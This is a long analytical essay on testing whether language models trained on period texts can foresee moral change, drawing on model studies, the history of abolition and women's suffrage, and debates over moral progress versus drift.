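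Ramezani and colleagues call their approach descriptive and leave moral forecasting to future work. Asking a modern chatbot to rate the attitudes in old texts, instead of using statistics, is risky. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a historical lexicon of hateful language, reports that modern models tend to classify words that are offensive today as having always been derogatory, even if they were once neutral. Partly for this reason, the lexicon's creators abandoned a fully automated judge and checked the results by hand after each step.

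### Models of each decade's novels

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, questioned models instead of measuring words. They collected 593 novels, mostly bestsellers, published from 1950 to 2019, and retrained three modern models separately on each decade's books. Each model completed sentences designed to reveal assumptions, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". The researchers collected 50 completions per sentence and used GPT-4 to sort them.

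The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 70B. Rows don't add up to 100% because each column comes from a different sentence or shows only some of the answers.

| Novels from | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Woman's fiancé: same-sex couple | Mathematician is Black | Monument defacer linked to Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
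| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the rise in female CEOs in the 1990s reflects third-wave feminism, and that the rise in the association with Islam in the 2000s reflects attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The samples are too small to support such precise explanations. With 50 completions, the increase in female CEOs from 4% to 12% is a difference of four answers, which could easily be chance. The association with Islam had already reached 34% in the 1960s and 36% in the 1980s. The fall in Black mathematicians, from 14 answers to three, is harder to dismiss as chance, and it suggests that attitudes in books don't all become more liberal.

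When asked to describe the 1950s, the retrained Llama used names of people and places from that decade's novels 23% of the time, up from 0.4% before retraining. The three models also became more alike. Each made the nurse a woman in about 70% of completions, which supports the researchers' view that the books mattered more than the model's design.

But the models still had information about later decades. The term "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, yet the 1950s model completed the sentence about one. Madhusudan and colleagues present this as an advantage over word embeddings, which can't represent a word that is missing from the texts. For a test of anticipation, though, it is a defect, because the model's information about CEOs, perhaps including who tends to be one, comes from its original, modern training. ProgressGym's retrained models have the same defect.

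### What vintage models answer

Vintage models should avoid that problem, and their developers say the models share the moral outlook of their period. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like Ranke-4B reproduce the beliefs and "normative judgments" of their time more reliably than prompted modern models do. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend users. Neither article reports how often a model condemns slavery, supports votes for women or approves of women's paid work.

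Even a clear answer on slavery or women's votes would often not show foresight. By talkie's cutoff at the end of 1930, slavery had been illegal in the United States for 65 years, and British and American women could vote. A model that approved of both changes would only be repeating established opinion. Ranke-4B's earliest cutoff is 1913, when at least the question of whether British and American women should vote in national elections was still open.

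The most systematic evidence comes from *Time Machine Experiments*, which compared talkie with GPT-5.5, a modern model, on 12 moral questions. The topics included married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and the death penalty, but not slavery or suffrage. The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the questions. On interracial marriage, for example, talkie's answer was "unsuccessful", on the grounds that differences of race were "hostile to harmony in marriage".

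The result suggests that a vintage model's most common answer will often be the one that later opinion rejected. But ten out of 12 is not an estimate of how much morality in general has changed, because the researchers deliberately chose contested questions. GPT-5.5's answers are also a poor substitute for a later consensus, since people still disagree on some of the questions, such as the death penalty.

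It is less clear whether talkie represents the opinion of 1930. The researchers could compare talkie's usual answer with an early Gallup poll on eight of the questions, and it matched the majority on five. Random coin flips would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so a mismatch could mean that talkie was wrong about 1930 or that opinion had changed by the time of the poll.

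Talkie's answers also varied between runs. The researchers sampled it 25 times on each question, and its answers on euthanasia and on spanking children fell on both sides. They used "justifiable" as its answer on spanking, but someone who had asked only once might have received the opposite answer and concluded that talkie had anticipated later moral views.

If a model gives one verdict 55% of the time and the opposite verdict 45% of the time, the less common verdict has about a 31% chance of appearing more often in 25 samples. If the split is 70 to 30, the chance drops to about 2%. So 25 samples are enough to identify a strong tendency but not a slight one. Estimating the split to within five percentage points would take almost 400 samples.

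More samples don't fix a flawed prompt. Talkie's output treated a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy as a reference to childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately". The reasons in its output also need careful interpretation, because the researchers first obtained a one-word verdict, then inserted it into a second prompt that asked for the reason. The stated reason therefore can't have produced the verdict, and it may be only what people of the period usually wrote to support that verdict.

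*Wieszcz-XIX* gives a starker example of how much the prompt and the model matter. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two Polish models produced a stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented figures that contradicted each other. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The paper acknowledges that these are single samples. The samples show that the models learned antisemitic ways of writing from their training texts, but not how often they would use them unprompted.

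People may nevertheless treat such answers as evidence about the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, 121 people talked to talkie and tried to predict its moral verdicts. Their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among 119 people who did the same with GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers caution that talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed.

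No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have scored a vintage model on moral changes that came after its cutoff. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) proposes a similar test for ordinary models, using 16 measures of American opinion from the General Social Survey. In one example, GPT-4o receives the percentage of Americans who considered same-sex relations "not wrong at all" in selected years, from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and must predict the figure for 2024. The baselines include "no change" and a straight-line trend.

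This design has clear labels, and a model whose training ended in 2023 can't have seen a survey from 2024. But the design tests foresight only over the few years since the model's cutoff. Because the model receives the earlier percentages, it could do well by extending the trend without considering any moral argument. The most informative cases would be reversals, where extending the trend gives the wrong answer. Ghenis cites research suggesting that American support for LGBTQ rights has recently declined after years of growth.

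### The minority inside the average

*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by one of talkie's early testers, describes a vintage LLM as "a simulated collectivity" rather than a single person. Göttlich and colleagues call their models "aggregate witnesses" on their project page. This seriously complicates tests of moral foresight, because the views that later prevailed usually began as minority views.

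In 1867, the House of Commons rejected John Stuart Mill's proposal to give women the vote by 196 votes to 73. If a model imitated those members perfectly, about 27% of its answers would favor the proposal. An examiner who recorded only the most common answer would miss this minority view and conclude that the model had failed to anticipate women's suffrage.

Where a vote or petition roughly shows the minority's size, the examiner can check whether the model underrepresents it. Training could easily cause this. For example, in *A Language Model from 1913*, 15 of the conversations used to post-train one version take their answers word for word from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, when every member was a man.

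But reproducing a minority's view at the right frequency is still only imitation. To find out whether the model ranks the minority's arguments highly, the examiner has to separate the strength of an argument from the popularity of its conclusion. Surprisingness alone can't do this, because it favours familiar arguments. A more useful measure is how far an argument moves the model's verdict:

shift = log₂(odds of the verdict after the argument) − log₂(odds before it)

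Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.20 that women should be allowed to vote. After reading Mill's speech it gives 0.40, and after reading an opponent's speech instead it gives 0.12 (all three numbers are invented). Mill's speech shifts the odds in favour of women voting by 1.42 bits, and the opponent's shifts them against it by 0.87 bits. The model still favours the majority's view in all three cases, but it responds more to the minority's argument.

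The examiner would need to rule out simpler explanations. A language model predicts that a speech in favour of something will end in favour of it, even if the reasons are bad. One control is to replace Mill's reasons with irrelevant ones while keeping his conclusion and style. If the shift is just as large, the model is responding to the side he took. Another is to show the model both speeches, in both orders, and ask what an impartial listener would decide.

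The test also has to include minorities whose cause failed. In the 1850s, some white Southerners used pamphlets and speeches to campaign for reopening the African slave trade to the United States, which Congress had banned from 1808. If an 1850 model responded as favorably to their arguments as to the abolitionists', its response to the abolitionists would not be evidence of moral foresight.

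## Could abolition or votes for women have been foreseen?

It is fair to penalize a model for missing a moral change only if someone who had read the same texts could have foreseen it. For British abolition, a careful reader in 1780 would have found plenty of evidence that people thought slavery was wrong, but very little that they would act against it.

### Disapproval without a movement

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that it has never taken much moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong. By the 1780s antislavery feeling was widespread, and people who learned how the Atlantic slave trade worked were often horrified. Most of them then carried on as before. Brown thinks people normally behave this way, himself included. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he considers his own meat-eating indefensible but still eats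 meat.

Brown therefore tries to explain why some people organised. The Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, and by the 1770s they were requiring members not to own slaves. At first they wanted only to keep their own community pure. Then American colonists who objected to Parliament's laws began to appeal to natural rights, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of the people they enslaved. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists blamed British slave ships. Neither side was proposing to end slavery, which most people had thought of as just how the world was. But the quarrel led people to see slavery as something others could be blamed for, and it made opposing slavery a mark of virtue. In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade.

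Brown argues that ideas alone could not have produced the antislavery movement, because the idea of natural rights had existed for centuries without anyone building such a movement on it. Quakers in Barbados, a sugar colony that depended on slaves, never became significant abolitionists, unlike Quakers in Pennsylvania, which had slaves but did not depend on them.

Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely". He is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he says that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable but declines to call it unlikely. He accepts that nobody can prove the point either way.

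Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all considered it an unalterable fact, and that nobody could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. If so, a model that faithfully reflected the views of 1780 would classify slavery as wrong and predict that it would continue. An examiner using the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 as the label would mark the moral answer right, even though it only repeats a common opinion, and mark the reasonable forecast wrong. Asking whether Africans and Europeans were equals would test moral judgement better, because, as Brown notes, just about every European, abolitionists included, believed in racial inferiority in some form.

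A later cutoff doesn't always make the forecast easier. In 1792 the House of Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the British slave trade gradually, and then chose 1796 as the final year. A model trained on text up to the end of 1792 could reasonably have predicted abolition by 1796. But the House of Lords delayed, the French Revolution made reform suspect, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

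### Accounts that make abolition likely

In the best-known rival account, *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because industrialists wanted free trade instead of protected colonial sugar. On this view, someone who followed the economics could have foreseen abolition.

The claim about profits turned out to be wrong. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy was lucrative well into the nineteenth century, and Brown adds that the movement arose when the trade was at its height. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that antislavery policy cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. A forecaster in 1787 who assumed that Parliament would follow the national economic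 interest would have predicted that the trade would continue.

Figueroa and Fouka defend a different economic explanation, in which industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already held liberal values. They collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. They estimated how industrial each of 9,134 parishes was using underground coal and fifteenth-century water mills, which the campaign could not have influenced. Parishes that industrialised more sent more petitions. On a surviving Manchester petition from 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign early.

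Members of Parliament with industrial interests also voted against slavery more often in 1833. Only one of the manufacturers had links to plantations, compared with 30% of the members with merchant interests, 15% of the gentry and 7% of those with noble titles. Financial interest can't be the whole explanation, because the nobles had fewer ties to slavery than the merchants but didn't support abolition any more than they did. Industrialists appealed more to harm and fairness in their speeches, even on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence that support for free trade drove the votes, which counts against Williams's argument.

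This is good evidence about who joined the campaign, but it doesn't show that a campaign was bound to start. In Figueroa and Fouka's model, joining becomes easier as more people join. Such a campaign can stay small for decades or grow very quickly, depending on slight differences at the start. Their findings are therefore compatible with Brown's. Industrial growth could have made a campaign likely to win once the Quakers and the American Revolution had started one.

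The lack of several independent abolition movements is weaker evidence that abolition was contingent than it seems. If abolition had been inevitable, according to 80,000 Hours, several such movements should have appeared over the course of history, but only one lasted. Once Britain had begun to suppress other countries' slave trades, however, no later movement could have been independent of it. The centuries before 1787 are still evidence for contingency because they produced no lasting movement, though no society then had an industrial economy.

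Brown also says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, which seems too strong. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and in 1793 the uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, forced French officials there to declare the enslaved free. It seems much easier to have predicted that people somewhere would organise against slavery by 1900 than that the British Parliament would pass an abolition Act in 1833.

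### Votes for women: the direction and the date

The case for women's suffrage was in print long before any national parliament accepted it. In 1790 the French philosopher Condorcet argued that people have rights because they can reason and form moral ideas, and that women can do both. In Britain in 1825, William Thompson drew on Anna Wheeler's ideas to attack James Mill's claim that the votes of fathers and husbands already protected women's interests. Mary Smith's petition of 1832 made the argument about taxation. The training data of a model with an 1850 cutoff could therefore have included nearly every argument that campaigners used in 1910.

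The same arguments succeeded at very different times in different countries. Women gained the national vote in New Zealand in 1893, Finland in 1906, the United States in 1920 and Switzerland in 1971. In France, Condorcet's country, they didn't gain it until 1944, partly because the Senate kept blocking bills that the lower house had passed.

British votes just before the First World War show how hard it would have been to predict when women would get the vote. In 1911 the Commons gave a limited women's suffrage bill its second reading by 255 to 88, but in 1912 it rejected a very similar bill by 222 to 208. Historians still disagree about how much the war mattered, but it forced Parliament to rewrite the voting rules, because many soldiers had lost the right to vote by living away from home.

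Women's suffrage still looks less dependent on luck than British abolition does. Legislatures in countries with different religions, parties and experiences of war all gave women the vote, whereas Brown traces most of the world's abolitions back to one empire. Countries also copied one another on suffrage, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if each had decided independently. It does support scoring the predicted direction separately from the date. If a model with only the knowledge available in 1850 had predicted that most parliamentary democracies would eventually let women vote, it would have been right about something important even if its date for Britain was 60 years off.

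### Did moral argument do the work?

A model that bases its predictions on the arguments in pamphlets will predict badly if those arguments had little to do with the result. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that this was the case in the United States. White abolitionists there relied on methods that moral philosophers still recommend, and in her account those methods largely failed to correct slavery's defenders.

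Appeals to the Golden Rule or to equality before God did not settle the dispute over slavery, because both sides accepted these principles and disagreed about how to apply them. A slaveholder could say that if he were a slave he would want a kind master, and that he was a kind master himself. Asking him to imagine changing places failed for the same reason. Philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but this did not help either. White abolitionists shared many of their opponents' authoritarian, biblical and racist premises, and a defence of slavery could be just as consistent as an attack on it.

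Some defenders of slavery even based their arguments on harm. George Fitzhugh claimed that slaves in the South were better off than workers in the North, an argument that comes up in the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*.

Anderson's explanation is that power biases the moral beliefs of those who hold it, and that correcting the bias takes "contentious politics", meaning active, practical resistance by the people subject to that power. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side, and roughly 180,000 Black men served in its army. Resistance also affected British policy. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act 20 months later.

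Anderson is persuasive about slaveholders, but moral arguments against slavery also had other audiences. About 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition against the slave trade in 1788. Most of them owned no slaves and had probably never met anyone from a plantation. Printed arguments and testimony must have persuaded many of them. Moral argument may work mainly on people who would lose nothing by accepting it, which would also fit what Figueroa and Fouka found.

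The treatment of victims can improve without their resistance. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and later generations legislated to protect small children and the environment that future people will inherit. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) studies abolition for lessons that campaigners against animal farming could use, although farmed animals can't campaign for themselves. But these cases don't show that argument alone would have freed anyone in Jamaica or Mississippi, and a test built on slavery may penalise a model for failing to foresee revolts and wars.

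### Were Bentham and Mill ahead of their time?

If some thinkers were reliably ahead of their contemporaries, a developer could copy their methods and worry less about predicting events. The usual candidates are the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who judged actions and laws by their effects on happiness, though their records are more mixed than their reputations suggest.

| Position | Later British law or policy | Match? |
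|---|---|---|
| Bentham, about 1785: stop punishing sex between men | Partly decriminalised in England and Wales, 1967 | Yes |
| Bentham, 1789: the suffering of animals matters | Act against cruelty to cattle, 1822 | Yes |
| Bentham, late 1770s: torture is acceptable in rare cases | UN convention against torture ratified, 1988 | No |
| Mill, 1859: despotism is legitimate for "barbarians" | Indian independence, 1947 | No |
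| Mill, 1861: educated people should have extra votes | End of multiple votes, 1948 | No |
| Mill, 1867: women should vote | Equal franchise, 1928 | Yes |
| Mill, 1868: keep hanging for the worst murders | Hanging for murder suspended, 1965 | No |

Three matches out of seven is not a fair score, because these are well-known positions rather than a random sample. The table does show that the same method produced both the successes and the failures. Mill's utilitarian reasoning led him to support women's suffrage and also to defend British rule in India, where he believed despotism would improve people. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, so the bias Anderson describes may have affected his judgement of the facts.

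Bentham's best prediction, his essay on sex between men, also had no influence on his contemporaries. He never published it, and it first appeared in print in 1978, so a vintage model could not have learned from it. Bentham dismissed natural rights as nonsense, although the language of natural rights helped make slavery a political issue.

Later admirers choose their heroes knowing which causes succeeded. The philosopher William MacAskill, according to Wyman-McCarthy, keeps a picture on his desk of Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados and staged shocking protests against slave-owning members of his own church. Lay deserves the admiration, but there were many other eccentrics in the 1730s, and people rarely honor the ones whose causes failed.

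Luck alone would make a few writers look prescient. If 1,000 writers had each tossed a coin to choose their positions on ten issues, about 11 of them would have agreed with later opinion on at least nine. A fair test would pick thinkers by how prominent they were at the time and score every moral position they took. Condorcet might do better than either Englishman, since he attacked slavery in 1781 and also defended women's rights, but he too comes to mind because those causes won.

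### Predicting opinion from the arguments on each side

Strimling and colleagues, whose forecasts for 2021 did slightly better than assuming no change, try to predict changes in moral opinion from the arguments on each side. Their first large test, in 2019, covered 74 issues and over 40 years of American opinion polls, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinions with a larger argument advantage, which in that test counted only appeals to harm and fairness, spread faster. Support for gay rights grew quickly because its opponents relied on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved slowly because both sides had strong arguments.

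Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, explain how the 2019 researchers measured this. Respondents answered a moral question and saw a list drawn from 15 general arguments, such as that someone is cruel or shows a lack of loyalty. They ticked the ones that supported their own answer, and then the ones they thought an opponent would use. Put simply:

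argument advantage = share ticking harm and fairness arguments for an opinion − share ticking them for its opposite

The measure would be useless if people credited their own side with the better arguments. Vartanova and colleagues checked for this bias with 568 Americans and 98 questions and found that liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which arguments belonged to which side.

The theory also assumes that appeals to loyalty, authority and purity sway only conservatives, while the other kinds sway almost anyone. Earlier persuasion experiments had given mixed results, but *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports supporting evidence from an experiment with 375 people and nine issues.

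Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025). They had 965 people in Greece and the United States rate the arguments, then compared the ratings with changes in opinion in international surveys since the 1980s. The correlation was 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83), so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinions changed.

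That is impressive for such a simple measure, but it doesn't mean that the theory usually gets the direction right. In the full data, opinion moved as predicted on 19 issues and the opposite way on 11, and the other three had a value that rounds to zero. The worst miss was equal rights for immigrants, which had one of the largest argument advantages but lost support. The 33 issues also overlap, since three concern abortion and two homosexuality.

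The theory includes a formula that bears on long delays. If the same share *p* of liberals and conservatives holds an opinion, then in each period the share among liberals grows by

*d* × *s* × *a* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *d* is the chance of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion, *s* is the basic chance that the argument changes the hearer's mind, and *a* is the argument advantage. Conservatives follow later, as they meet more people who have changed sides. At *p* = 0.02, growth is about a thirteenth as fast as at *p* = 0.5. An opinion can therefore have the better arguments for generations and still look hopeless, as women's suffrage might have looked in 1832.

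Slavery is harder to fit into this model. If Brown is right, disapproval was already common in the 1780s but had not led to action, which the formula leaves out. The American Revolution was also a very large singular event, and Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't predict shifts caused by such events.

Another weakness of the ratings as a guide to history is that they came from people alive today. A respondent in 2026 who is asked how someone might defend slavery may not think of Fitzhugh's claim about northern workers. A vintage model could supply ratings without hindsight. An examiner could ask a model with an 1850 cutoff which arguments each side would use, calculate the argument advantage, and compare it with what happened next.

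### How chance affects the score

Adam Smith considered slavery both cruel and inefficient, but he told his students in Glasgow in the 1760s that the love of domination would probably make it permanent. His moral judgement was right, but his forecast was poor. Slave traders in South Carolina, whose moral judgement was far worse, correctly expected Congress to ban imports as soon as the Constitution allowed, in 1808, and brought about 40,000 captives into Charleston in the four years before.

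If abolition depended partly on luck, even a perfect forecaster would have scored badly. Suppose that in 1780 there was a 20% chance of a mass campaign against slavery, a 60% chance that such a campaign would win by 1833, and a 5% chance of abolition without one (all invented). The correct forecast was then

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

Because abolition happened, this forecast gets a Brier score of 0.71, against 0.01 for the "always more liberal" rule at 90%.

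The examiner can reduce the role of luck by asking conditional questions, such as whether Parliament would abolish slavery by 1833 if a mass campaign arose. The correct answer in this example is 0.60, which scores 0.16. Conditional questions come closer to testing whether the model understands how people respond when someone presses a moral argument on them. But the condition can give away the outcome, just as the date can, so the list should also include conditions that never came true, such as a British victory over the American colonists, even though nobody can score the answers to those questions.

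Rewarding a model for such forecasts will teach it about wars, party politics and economic interests as well as moral argument, and that knowledge would have helped the Charleston traders as much as the abolitionists.

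## Is later consensus evidence of progress or only of drift?

A model that correctly forecast every moral change would have learned something about ethics only if moral opinion tends to improve. If moral opinion has no such tendency, its changes are moral drift. Drift can be random, or it can be a steady trend whose cause, such as rising incomes, has nothing to do with moral truth.

### The argument from a worldwide trend

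The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the record of moral change is good evidence of progress. He is a moral realist, meaning he believes some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that humanity has become more liberal because liberalism is correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

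Many past societies accepted slavery, but no country's law permits it now. By Huemer's count there were no genuine democracies in 1800, and about half of all countries are democracies today. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Attitudes to torture, conquest, racial segregation and women's suffrage moved in the same liberal direction, and Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes moved the other way.

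Huemer argues that these moral changes can't be a random walk, because they fit one coherent outlook, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Explaining each change separately, for instance by saying that industry made slavery unprofitable, would make it a coincidence that they all went the same way. Genetic evolution is much too slow to be the cause. He compares ethics to astronomy, where cultures started with incompatible stories about the origin of the Earth and converged once they saw the evidence.

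In Huemer's account, most people absorb the morality of their society, but a few are slightly less biased than the rest. Even they rarely see the whole truth, so they argue for something a little better than the prevailing view. John Locke, for example, defended religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and more often hold influential positions. The next generation then starts from the improved norm. If moral beliefs become more accurate in this way, and slavery is seriously unjust, it was predictable that people would eventually recognise the injustice and abolish slavery.

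If Huemer is right, the delayed label measures moral truth with some error, and later labels are usually more accurate. A good model with an 1800 cutoff should often get the next change in moral views right, though nobody should expect it to reach the views of 2026 in one step.

But his list of issues is open to challenge. Support for equal rights for immigrants fell in the international surveys that Strimling and colleagues used. The direction of the trend also depends on when someone looks. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that an observer in 1750 could have inferred a trend towards colonialism. European empires had by then been growing for more than 250 years.

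One character in the dialogue notes that people in a dozen civilisations now wear neckties, which doesn't make ties the objectively correct fashion. Societies that trade with, conquer and imitate one another can converge on almost anything. The 48 governments that voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 had negotiated its text together, so they did not arrive at its principles independently.

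### Wealth, self-interest and empathy

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Huemer in *Testing Moral Progress* that if people are learning moral facts, the pace of moral change should match the pace at which they gain relevant experience or do relevant thinking. The rapid changes of the last two centuries therefore need an explanation. This is not a very serious problem for Huemer, since printing, schooling and a larger population probably produced far more moral argument than before.

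Moral learning should also be worldwide, because anyone who knows what other people believe can learn much more from them than from private reflection. It might therefore explain a change in the world's average opinion, but it can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time.

Hanson's remaining test is less obvious. Huemer says moral change is too steady to be a random walk, but Hanson replies that the opinions of a rational learner *should* follow a random walk. The reason is that today's estimate already takes account of whatever the learner expects to find out:

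expected value of tomorrow's estimate = today's estimate

Suppose a reader in 1800 is 50% sure that slavery is wrong and expects another year of thought to make her 90% sure. She should be 90% sure already. If opinion moves in a predictable direction, people are failing to use information available to them.

This objection is sound against the idea that people are ideal reasoners, but Huemer doesn't claim they are. In his account, people find it hard to stray far from their neighbours' views, so they would correct a large error in many small steps, all in the same direction. A steady trend is compatible with that account, but equally compatible with slow adjustment to something other than moral truth.

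Hanson thinks rising wealth explains the shift toward liberal values. One of the two main factors on which national values differ correlates strongly with average income. It rises as nations grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the factor. This factor includes many of the values on Huemer's list. Huemer had objected that the rich aristocrats of the past were not liberal, but a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. For example, rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people in the same country, but rich countries don't save a larger share than poor ones.

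Hanson thinks wealth explains moral change so much better than moral learning does that the choice "isn't even close". That is too confident, because wealth could also help people learn, by paying for schools and reducing fear. But if wealth changes values without improving anyone's moral judgement, a label taken from later consensus only measures what people come to value as they get richer, and a model could score well by forecasting incomes.

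Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a different explanation, based on self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being bullied by their rulers, so majorities that gain power tend to demand protection. As governments suppress violence, people also see less suffering, become more sensitive to it, and adopt stricter norms against it. In Europe, public burnings gave way to public hangings, then to private hangings, and in many countries to the end of the death penalty. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, since empathy evolved to help animals care for relatives and cooperate.

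He also thinks liberal values are partly a return to something older. Every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed refuses to let one man give orders to another. Hierarchy came back when people settled to farm. Foragers were much less liberal towards outsiders, and in one survey of such societies war accounted for between 8% and 59% of men's deaths. But a fall in violence needn't mean a change of values. The American murder rate roughly halved between the 1990s and 2019, though Americans already disapproved of murder in 1990.

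The same historical facts can often support either side. In 1793 the French revolutionaries, who had demanded equality for themselves, banned women's political clubs. Cofnas would say they were pursuing their own interests, because men who had recognised a truth about equality would have applied it to women. Huemer could say they had seen part of the truth, as Locke had.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that the debunking argument has a gap. Self-interest might track moral truth if moral truths are facts about what rational, self-interested people would agree to, as philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes believe. Cofnas concludes only that convergence on liberal values doesn't favour either realism or its rivals. If Cofnas's explanation is right, the label measures which groups had gained enough power or sympathy by the label date.

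### Why random drift looks like progress

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, represents a culture's values as 26 numbers, each between −1 and +1. One number might stand for racial egalitarianism, with one society at +0.8 and another at −0.3. In the random walk theory, which is the simplest kind of drift, the numbers change with no preferred direction. In the arc of history theory, each number has a correct value, and cultures tend to move towards it, slowly and with setbacks.

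People in a society whose values wander at random will still see progress when they look back. Suppose each value takes one random step per decade. The steps are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The difference between a value now and the same value *k* decades ago is the sum of the steps in between:

value now − value *k* decades ago = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ

Squaring this sum gives *k* squared steps, which average σ² each, and products of different steps, such as *e*₁*e*₂. The products average zero because the steps are independent. So for all 26 values together:

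expected squared distance = 26 × *k* × σ²

On average, the further back people look, the less the past resembles their current values. If each step is 0.05 up or down (an invented figure), the expected squared distance from current values is 0.65 for a society one century ago, 1.30 for two centuries and 2.60 for four. People who judge other societies by their own values will conclude that history has been improving all along, even though it has not.

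If 26 values drifted randomly and independently, almost every possible history would look like an ascent from 1826 to 1926 to 2026, not only the average of those histories. For a single value, the society of 1826 has about a 35% chance of being closer to the views of 2026 than the society of 1926 is. For all 26 values together, the chance is just under 1%. In reality many values move together, so the record would be less smooth than this.

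The formula gives the same distance in both directions, so a visitor from 1826 would find the values of 2026 as far from her own as people in 2026 find those of 1826. The values of 2226 will probably be about as far from those of 2026. The limits at −1 and +1 eventually slow the growth in distance, but with these steps a typical value moves only about 0.32 in four centuries.

This explains why agreement with present values is such weak evidence of progress, but not why opinion in many countries would move in the same direction on the same issue, which is the stronger part of Huemer's case.

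If values followed a random walk, the delayed label would measure only where opinion had drifted. The best forecast would always be that nothing changes, and no model could beat it except by luck. Consistent with this, ProgressGym's best score for predicting later centuries came from a method that followed present values, though its historical models are too unreliable for this to mean much. If a properly isolated vintage model repeatedly beat the "nothing changes" forecast, that would be evidence against a random walk, but it wouldn't show that the changes were improvements.

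### Telling the explanations apart

*Value evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that no evidence could ever show that morality has improved. It challenges readers to describe a society that believes for a hundred years that its ancestors had better values, yet keeps its own. Such a society would presumably adopt the older values. So people's preference for their own values is not evidence for those values, but other observations could still distinguish progress from drift.

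| Observation | Random walk | Values follow wealth | People learn moral truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one century's change predict the next's? | No | Yes, while incomes keep rising | Yes, if people correct errors slowly |
| What happens to societies with little contact? | They grow apart | They converge if their incomes do | They converge even if their incomes don't |
| What happens when a country becomes much poorer? | Nothing in particular | Its values move back | It mostly keeps its values |
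| What do people think after learning both sides' case? | No general pattern | It depends on how rich their society is | They tend to prefer the better view |

Trends in opinion are slight evidence against a pure random walk. When Strimling and colleagues forecast American opinion, extending past trends did a little better than assuming no change. But fashions also have momentum, and Schwitzgebel allows that a random walk could have inertia for decades or even centuries.

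A weak trend is also very hard to detect. Suppose a value moves in the liberal direction in 60% of decades and the other way in 40%. A researcher would need about 150 decades of data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin flip. No country has 1,500 years of usable opinion data, so the researcher would have to combine many societies, which is valid only if they are fairly independent.

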